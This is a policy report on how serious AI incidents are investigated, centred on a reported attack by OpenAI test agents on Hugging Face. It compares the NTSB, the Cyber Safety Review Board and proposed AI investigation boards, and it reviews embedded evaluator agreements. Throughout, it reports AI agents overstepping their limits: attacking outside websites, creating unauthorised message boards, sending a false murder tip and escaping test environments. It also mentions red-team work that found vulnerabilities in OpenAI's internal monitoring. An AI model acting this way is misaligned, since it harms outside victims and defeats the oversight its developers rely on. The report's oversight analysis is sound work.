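Hawley built much of his case on METR and Redwood's findings, but he went beyond them when he wrote that there was evidence OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the evaluations continue. MeriTalk points out that the investigators had not determined when the company became aware of the behaviour. They did report that several OpenAI researchers had told them the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. This shows that some staff knew about the boards by August, but it doesn't establish what anyone knew on 8 July. Hawley may have had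 other evidence, and his accusation may be correct. For now, neither side has published evidence that settles the most important factual question about OpenAI's conduct, which is whether it knew of the behaviour when it let the evaluations continue. The inquiry's narrow scope has made it easier for each side to claim support from the same report.

A Senate subcommittee can issue subpoenas, a compulsory power that METR lacked. Hawley's letter was only a first step, and an incomplete reply carries no penalty. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the senators by pointing to the company's own "extensive investigation" and detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to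 assess its models. Those agencies would have technical staff, which a congressional subcommittee generally does not. Hawley's investigation has no known findings so far.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has stronger tools. It can demand documents and written answers and ask a court to enforce the demand. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported, so the attack can't have been the original reason. The FTC normally keeps an investigation confidential until it sues, settles or closes the case, so it could obtain the records Hawley wants without the public learning what is in them.

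The White House's AI office, the Super Intelligence Force, had to respond to Anthropic's October disclosures within weeks of its creation. It called the incidents an unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, and the administration told AI companies to notify victims and deal with the consequences. The office's statement repeated what Anthropic had told it about whether the activity had stopped, according to The Insider. The government therefore relied on the developer for that information, although it was among the victims.

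Investigators without legal powers have so far published far more about these incidents than public bodies with such powers. This is partly because legal investigations are slow and most of these are only a few months old, and partly because the investigators have different purposes. Hawley can use what he learns to argue for legislation, and the FTC can use it to build a case, but neither has to publish a full account of what happened. METR and Redwood had agreed to produce only such an account.

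### Findings without access

Some evidence comes from people who have no agreement with a developer and no power over it. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, detected an unsuccessful and fairly crude attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents it believed were OpenAI's. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the sites of other federal agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

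Because Transluce did not need OpenAI's consent, OpenAI could not set the scope of the work or redact the conclusions, which is an advantage over the METR inquiry. But even the link to OpenAI was a presumption. An outsider may be able to see that someone attacked a website and roughly how, but the agents' instructions, the model they ran on and any warnings that staff received are in the developer's files. A finding like this is therefore most useful as a reason to open an inquiry and as a check on whether the developer's own list of incidents is complete.

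Affected organisations can contribute in the same way. Philadelphia's police revealed the false murder tip in a press release. Such accounts are valuable because the developer can't edit them, but they are patchy. Whoever sent the tip had left the name and contact fields blank, so it looked like any other anonymous message. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July hadn't known anything was wrong. Some victims also prefer not to be identified. Anthropic's October report withheld the names of the federal, state and local bodies whose websites its models had affected, because those bodies had asked it to.

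## What do permanent national accident boards show about powers and independence?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, can compel evidence and must publish its findings, so people who want a public investigator for AI often take it as their model. None of the bodies that looked into the Hugging Face attack had both that power and that duty.

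Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975, because the board might have to criticise the department's regulators. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same political party.

### How an NTSB inquiry starts

The NTSB can act without an accusation. This avoids a major weakness of Article 90, under which nothing happens until one government accuses another. Federal law requires the NTSB to establish the facts and probable cause of civil aviation accidents in the United States, although it can leave some of the fieldwork to the aviation regulator. It can choose which road crashes to investigate, and it mostly picks those that might yield new lessons.

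An aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident. It must also report certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Until investigators take over, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all related records, and may disturb the wreckage only for a few reasons, such as rescuing people. Investigators can enter the site, inspect company records and facilities, and subpoena documents and witnesses. If a company ignores a subpoena, the NTSB can ask a federal court to enforce it.

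These powers do not help if nobody made a record. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Boeing's workers had removed and refitted the panel without replacing the bolts that held it. Boeing told the NTSB that it could find no record of the work, and the factory's security system had recorded over the video. Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the workers on the team concerned. Boeing then supplied the names, but the NTSB still had no record of the work.

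The NTSB found a similar gap when it investigated Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) describes two crashes in which Ford cars using the system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. The NTSB found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation and that the system for detecting distracted drivers had missed their glances away from the road. It also found that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often can't report these crashes properly.

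LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. A new investigator with subpoena power would therefore also need a rule, in force before any incident, on what records developers must keep.

The NTSB announced its conclusions in the BlueCruise inquiry on 31 March 2026, just over two years after the crashes, whereas METR and Redwood published their report 46 days after the Hugging Face attack began. Two years is a long time in AI, where developers now replace their leading models within months. Findings about how a company makes decisions would stay useful for longer than findings about a particular model. The NTSB can also publish preliminary facts and urgent recommendations while an inquiry continues.

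The NTSB also has far more practice than any of the treaty bodies. The United States had about 1,200 civil aviation accidents in 2023, mostly involving small private aircraft, and the NTSB handled them along with selected road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents. It had roughly 400 staff and a budget of $140 million in 2024. A steady supply of cases keeps its investigators employed and experienced, which would be harder for a body that dealt only with major AI incidents.

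### The party system

The NTSB does not employ enough specialists to understand every aircraft and engine, so it brings companies into its investigations. It can name as a "party" any organisation whose staff or products were involved in the accident and that can supply useful technical experts. Typical parties to an airliner investigation are the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. Only the aviation regulator has a legal right to take part.

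Experts from the parties work in groups led by an NTSB investigator, examining evidence such as the engines or the maintenance records. The parties help collect and check facts and can propose findings. They may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information about the investigation without permission. NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the board members vote on the final report in public. OpenAI had more influence over METR and Redwood's report than the parties have over an NTSB report.

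The main criticism is that a manufacturer has a strong interest in the outcome. It may face lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it learns about the evidence before the victims' families do. Its engineers may sincerely favour an explanation involving pilot error, and they know best which awkward documents exist. In 2000, RAND, a research organisation that the NTSB had asked to review its methods, found that the system involved inherent conflicts of interest and recommended that the NTSB make more use of outside experts with no stake in the accident.

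Defenders reply that the manufacturer's engineers often know things that no outsider could work out in time, and that a company can fix a dangerous part sooner if its staff help find the fault. Parties also watch each other. A pilots' union is unlikely to let an aircraft manufacturer blame the crew without good evidence, and an engine maker does not want to be blamed for a faulty wing.

The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, because Tesla had publicly released information about the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn voluntarily. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information about the panel investigation after a Boeing executive discussed it with journalists. Neither company could end an investigation by leaving it, since the NTSB could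 still subpoena the company's records.

The reply to the conflict-of-interest criticism is persuasive for airliners but weaker for AI. When an incident happens inside a developer's own testing system, the developer alone may have made the model, run the test and kept the logs. Hugging Face could have been a useful second party to an inquiry into the July attack, but it knew little about what happened inside OpenAI. An AI investigator that copied the party system would therefore need its own independent technical staff, or outsiders such as METR, to do some of the checking that competing parties do after a plane crash.

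### Cause without liability

NTSB investigations are meant to establish facts, not determine liability. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using any part of the board's report as evidence, though they can use its investigators' factual reports. Separating investigations from liability gives companies and witnesses less reason to withhold information, and lets the NTSB criticise several organisations without first deciding what each owes the victims.

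The board still has to state the probable cause of an accident, which can sound like blame. In June 2025 it attributed the loss of the Boeing panel mainly to Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. In the BlueCruise case, Ford emphasised that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures, according to Skores. Ford's point is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as designed and still let drivers stop paying attention. An inquiry into whether an AI developer's safeguards were adequate could easily end in a similar disagreement.

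The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. The Department of Transportation has to reply formally to the recommendations it receives, and by the NTSB's own count, recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. An AI developer might follow a fact-finding body's recommendations just as often, but no long-established safety regulator would be pressing it to do so.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

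The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do something similar for computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and it began work in February 2022. Its supporters often made the comparison with aviation, and DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) opens with investigations of plane crashes and oil spills. But the board lacked much of what makes the NTSB effective. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), its members were senior officials and industry experts with other full-time jobs, and it had no subpoena power.

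The board nevertheless produced one very critical report, on a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed the intrusion, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had publicly suggested how the hackers obtained the key, and later realised it had no evidence for this explanation. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

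Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, so compulsory powers are not always necessary. But it sold a great deal of software to the government whose email the hackers had read, which gave it a strong commercial reason to cooperate. The case doesn't show how a company with less to lose would have behaved. The board's members also came from an industry with few neutral experts, and some had to stand aside when a case involved their employer or its competitors.

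Supporters of the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted Congress to give it a firmer legal basis and more power. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have required the secretary of homeland security to establish the board, while keeping it inside the department. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a January 2024 hearing on the board's future, but Congress passed no such legislation.

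On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. In its memo, the department cited the misuse of resources and did not single out that inquiry, so it's unclear whether anyone meant to stop it. The inquiry ended anyway, because the department that hosted the board could remove its members at will.

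### The Columbia board

After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA wrote a contingency plan that specified which government posts would supply the members of an investigation board if it lost another shuttle. Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, and NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the plan the same day. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, led the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

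The plan saved time, but it also let the agency under investigation choose the terms. Members of Congress objected that the board depended too heavily on NASA. O'Keefe changed the board's charter several times in the following weeks, giving it more control over its staff, its timetable and the release of its report. The board also gained members from outside government and grew to thirteen.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported on 26 August 2003, 206 days after the accident. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle's left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry. The board also asked why NASA had not recognised the danger while the shuttle was in orbit. Engineers had wanted images of the wing, but managers had not obtained them. The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam did. METR and Redwood's terms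 at OpenAI excluded findings of this kind.

Some doubts about the board's independence remained. NASA paid for the work, and about 400 NASA engineers supported a staff of more than 120. NASA also put the board's outside members on its payroll to avoid the open-meeting rules for advisory committees, so that witnesses could speak confidentially. The report was harsh, which suggests that these arrangements did not protect NASA. But NASA was a public agency whose budget Congress controlled, and members of Congress had made it change the board's charter within weeks. A private developer that set the terms of its own inquiry would face less pressure of this kind.

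### The case for a federal AI investigator

In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish what happened in the Hugging Face attack, and that those who had examined it did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

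Arnold and Llerena modeled their proposed investigator on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, would have staff able to examine AI systems, and could work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they proposed that investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, that Congress could protect some confidential information by law, and that a single agency could take priority over others.

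The institute had made part of this case a few weeks earlier, at an August event on AI agents escaping their test environments. According to the institute's own account (LawAI, 2026), Arnold said voluntary reports were insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and more insight into how developers use their models internally.

The trigger for an investigation would need careful drafting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A federal investigator limited to incidents that met a similar definition might have missed the case that prompted the proposal. A wide definition would cover more cases but make the safeguard of "clear triggers" less useful to developers.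 The NTSB handles this by investigating some kinds of accidents automatically and choosing among the rest.

States could also set up such investigations. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, designed for Utah. A state might move faster than Congress, but several states could end up investigating the same developer over the same incident.

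### Two bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed two boards. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Their bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS.

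| | Position in government | How an inquiry opens | Subpoena power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Independent agency | Automatically for aviation accidents, by selection for road crashes | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Inside DHS | At the direction of the president or the secretary | No |
| Markey's board | Independent | The board investigates major incidents and near misses | Yes |
| ROOT CAUSE board | Inside CISA | By majority vote, using published criteria | None reported |

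The proposed ROOT CAUSE board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, identify their causes and recommend ways to prevent more. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that it would have no regulatory or enforcement authority. The bill also sets rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and protecting sensitive material, and provides for regular congressional oversight.

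Access to information under the bill could mean a right to demand evidence or only a procedure for requesting it. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no subpoena power, and neither does ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Without the power to compel evidence, the board would depend on a developer's cooperation, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

The two outlets also describe the liability rule differently. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, while ExecutiveGov writes that nobody would face liability based on its findings. The first version limits only what the board may decide. The second would also restrict how courts and prosecutors could use its work, which would give developers a much better reason to cooperate.

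The majority vote would protect developers from an inquiry that only one member wanted, but it would also let a majority block an embarrassing case. The NTSB needs no such vote to investigate an aviation accident. Published criteria would make it easier to criticise a decision not to investigate.

Markey's bill would create a board closer to the NTSB. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to report its findings publicly. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* adds that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could investigate AI models that break out of their test environments, and gaps in government oversight.

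Both boards would cover the Hugging Face attack but few of the other disputes about safety commitments, because a developer that skips a promised test or crosses its own threshold has not caused a cyber incident. The ROOT CAUSE board might also have plenty of other work, since the bill comes amid a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

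### Duplicated inquiries and trade secrets

OpenAI already faces overlapping questions about the same events, including separate queries from senators reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Another board could request the same documents again and create more chances for witnesses to give inconsistent accounts.

Arnold and Llerena propose giving one agency priority. Federal law generally gives the NTSB's investigation priority over those of other federal agencies. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that someone may have caused an accident by an intentional criminal act, the NTSB must hand over the lead. Priority would not stop Congress, a state or a victim from pursuing its own case, so it would probably reduce duplication within the federal government but leave most duplication elsewhere.

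Developers also have secrets to protect, and the NTSB has long dealt with a similar problem. It cannot publish the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but it does publish the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. It can disclose a trade secret when public safety requires it, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. The important difference from METR's agreements is that the investigator, not the company, makes the final decision about disclosure.

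An AI investigator could do the same with a model's recorded reasoning or a developer's internal messages. Some conclusions would still rest on evidence the public could not see. A few congressional staff with suitable clearance could check those conclusions, but the secrecy would make it harder to persuade the developer's critics.

### Expertise

Most of the people best able to investigate frontier models work for the companies that make them, at salaries no government pays. A board inside CISA would have some security specialists from the start, but the agency has been shrinking. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* reported that CISA had lost roughly 1,000 staff since January 2025. In a statement later carried by Newsroom America, Representative James Walkinshaw said the agency had shrunk from nearly 3,400 people to about 2,200, a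 fall of around 35%.

Members of Congress have proposed ways to fix this. A bill introduced with the ROOT CAUSE Act would have CISA test a programme to recruit AI specialists from universities, national laboratories and private companies. Senate appropriators want to give the agency more money and protect its staffing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

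Using outside experts would be quicker, but Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was talking about checks on models before release, which would be a larger and more regular task than investigating occasional incidents. METR and Redwood examined the OpenAI attack with three investigators, so a small permanent staff that could call on such groups may be enough for most cases. The staff would have to make sure that experts who needed a developer's goodwill for other work did not go easy on that developer.

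### A board inside the government

CISA could become a subject of inquiries by its own ROOT CAUSE board. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October the White House demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design the reporting process. The next day CISA and two other agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. If a developer followed those practices and an incident still escalated, the board would have to ask whether CISA, its host agency, had given bad advice.

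The board would also be part of the department that removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. A law creating the new board would be harder to undo than an executive order, but the department might still be able to understaff it or leave its seats vacant. Rules on who may remove members and why would therefore matter a great deal.

Independent status gives an agency's members only limited protection from dismissal. The president can by law remove an NTSB member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving any of these reasons, and Brown sued. The NTSB kept working because it had other members, a professional staff and its own budget. This is a considerable advantage over the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose work ended when its members left.

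Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The next Congress may be more willing to give an investigator strong powers, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised many investigations of technology companies. But it may also be reluctant to hand any of those investigations to another body. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

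## What standing rights of outside inquiry at AI developers exist today?

Congress has not yet created an AI investigator, so the outsiders with the most access to a developer's records have it because the developer agreed. The most extensive agreement is between Anthropic and METR. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment staff. This is close to advance consent, because the team doesn't have to negotiate access after an incident.

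### The agreement between Anthropic and METR

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and preventing anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

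Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced the agreement the next day.

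Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

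These terms are much better than the ones METR had for its other recent work at Anthropic. The company could have vetoed METR's review of 20 October. It could also redact anything not already public from the November review, which found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own research threshold. According to Boston 25 News, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the November review, said it was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The heavy redactions in that review are therefore not evidence that the new terms have failed.

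The new terms might not have produced a fuller report. Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA. Some of the evidence about what was speeding up Anthropic's research might fall outside these categories, so the company would have no right to remove it. But Anthropic considered that evidence commercially sensitive and dangerous to publish, which would give it a strong incentive to interpret the categories broadly. A METR report on an equally sensitive subject would be the first real test of how narrow they are.

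METR's team can't see legally privileged information at all, and this exclusion could matter more in a dispute about a broken commitment. When a company expects a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry, its lawyers often take charge of the internal investigation, and much of what they and their consultants write may then be privileged. The original test scores and staff messages generally would not become privileged just because a lawyer later collected them. METR could therefore still reconstruct much of what happened, but it might not see the company's most candid account of why.

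METR can probably look into a disputed breach without waiting for Anthropic to ask. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says embedded evaluators can check that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". However, nobody outside the arrangement has a right to make METR investigate. A watchdog group that suspects Anthropic of skipping a test can send METR its evidence, but METR may not have time to look into it.

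### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, including METR. It says they should have expertise in testing frontier models and be independent, meaning that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. An evaluator that hopes to be chosen again, or by another developer, has a reason to be tactful even if it owns no shares.

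Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The middle level would provide more information and let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could publicly challenge. METR has employee-like access and similar publication rights.

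Anthropic requires newcomers to get its approval because, it says, they first need to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. This is understandable, since an inexperienced evaluator could misread a test or accidentally disclose something dangerous. But a newcomer that found a broken commitment in its first review would need Anthropic's permission to tell the public.

The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR says it takes no fee from developers and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore keep operating without Anthropic's cooperation, though it would lose access to the systems it studies. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, to embed evaluators, although Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent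 evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

Accenture is so large that its future is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's fees. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and a harsh public report on a leading developer could be awkward for that work. Pooled funding would make an evaluator's income depend less on the developer it examines, but would not by itself stop the developer from choosing the evaluator.

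### Ending the arrangement

No law requires Anthropic to give METR this level of access, so METR keeps it only as long as the company is willing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision caused concern within the British government. The institute is a government body, but it could rely only on an established practice of cooperation with Anthropic.

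A developer can also leave an outside inquiry without the public finding out. METR gave this option to the four companies in the pilot project behind its *Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could redact non-public information, but they had no right to approve the joint report. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced both its decision to allow silent withdrawal and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

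The option to leave silently probably made companies more willing to try something new, and all four stayed in long enough to appear in the report. As a permanent rule, it would remove one of the few deterrents to leaving. Russia at least had to notify the Swiss government when it withdrew from the Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission's procedure, and other governments could then criticise the decision. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR publicly, so it would struggle to hide an early end to it. But the main penalty would be damage to Anthropic's reputation, which the company might accept if METR were about to publish something more damaging.

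A disagreement is easier to handle if it doesn't end the arrangement. METR can say publicly that it disputes a redaction, which warns readers that the report may be missing something important. But METR can't restore the passage on its own authority, so Anthropic's redaction would stand for the time being.

### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot projects with four organisations. The projects differ considerably. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

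| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
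| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |

The six people in the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI in total if they all work full time, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and information from its monitoring systems, depending on what each project needs.

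Even so, this is much less than an employee can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the outside teams. Transluce set out its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, three days before OpenAI's announcement.

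The restrictions on talking to staff would be the biggest obstacle in a disputed breach. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee could therefore not tell the assessors in confidence that a colleague had skipped a safety test. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where one would expect to find discussion of a rushed release.

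OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can ask the company for a formal statement about things they have learned informally. A formal statement could help an assessor turn a conversation into usable evidence, but only if OpenAI confirms what the employee said.

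These limits do less damage to the work the assessors have agreed to do. Apollo can study whether a training method encourages deception without reading every message about the launch date. Narrow access can also produce unwelcome findings. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, in which they found several new vulnerabilities.

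But none of the four subjects is a past incident. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI. A team with full access to the company's incident records could judge fairly quickly whether that number is reasonable. According to the published descriptions of their work, nobody has asked the assessors to check it.

Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Such explanations reveal none of OpenAI's trade secrets and help readers judge how far to rely on a reassuring result. For example, if Apollo reported finding no sign of a problem, it could also disclose that OpenAI had refused access to the most relevant model.

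Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the projects do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He is right that the present terms fall short of it. When these pilots end and OpenAI has to decide what replaces them, it should become clearer whether the company has abandoned the pledge or is working up to it.

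### The European Commission

The European Commission can investigate AI developers without their permission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code.

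The European Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult a board of national representatives. A developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

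Outsiders can prompt an inquiry under the EU AI Act but can't demand one. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Companies that build products on a model can lodge a complaint about its developer. Watchdog groups have no equivalent right, but they can send evidence to the Commission or the panel. The UN Committee against Torture can act on outside information in much the same way.

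These powers would be useful in the dispute over whether OpenAI carried out the loss-of-control assessments it did not publish. The Commission could ask for each assessment, its date, and the names of those who approved it. It could fine OpenAI only for breaking the Act, not simply for breaking a promise, but the two are closely connected because OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, whose signatories commit to following their own safety frameworks.

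The Commission would have more difficulty with the Hugging Face attack. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the European market, and the Act largely excludes earlier research and testing. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission had no authority over it. The Commission might answer that the remaining agents ran on a publicly available model, or that the company's testing practices affect the safety of everything it releases. The Act's text leaves room for a long legal dispute on this point.

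The Act also doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation's results, and it requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission could therefore resolve a dispute to its own satisfaction and tell the public only that the case was closed.

European rules also encourage developers to use outside evaluators before release. The code of practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper says evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. A developer could describe anything from a few days of ordinary use to Apollo's four months as appropriate, and it would be hard to prove otherwise until the Commission sets a minimum.

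### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and publish annual reports.

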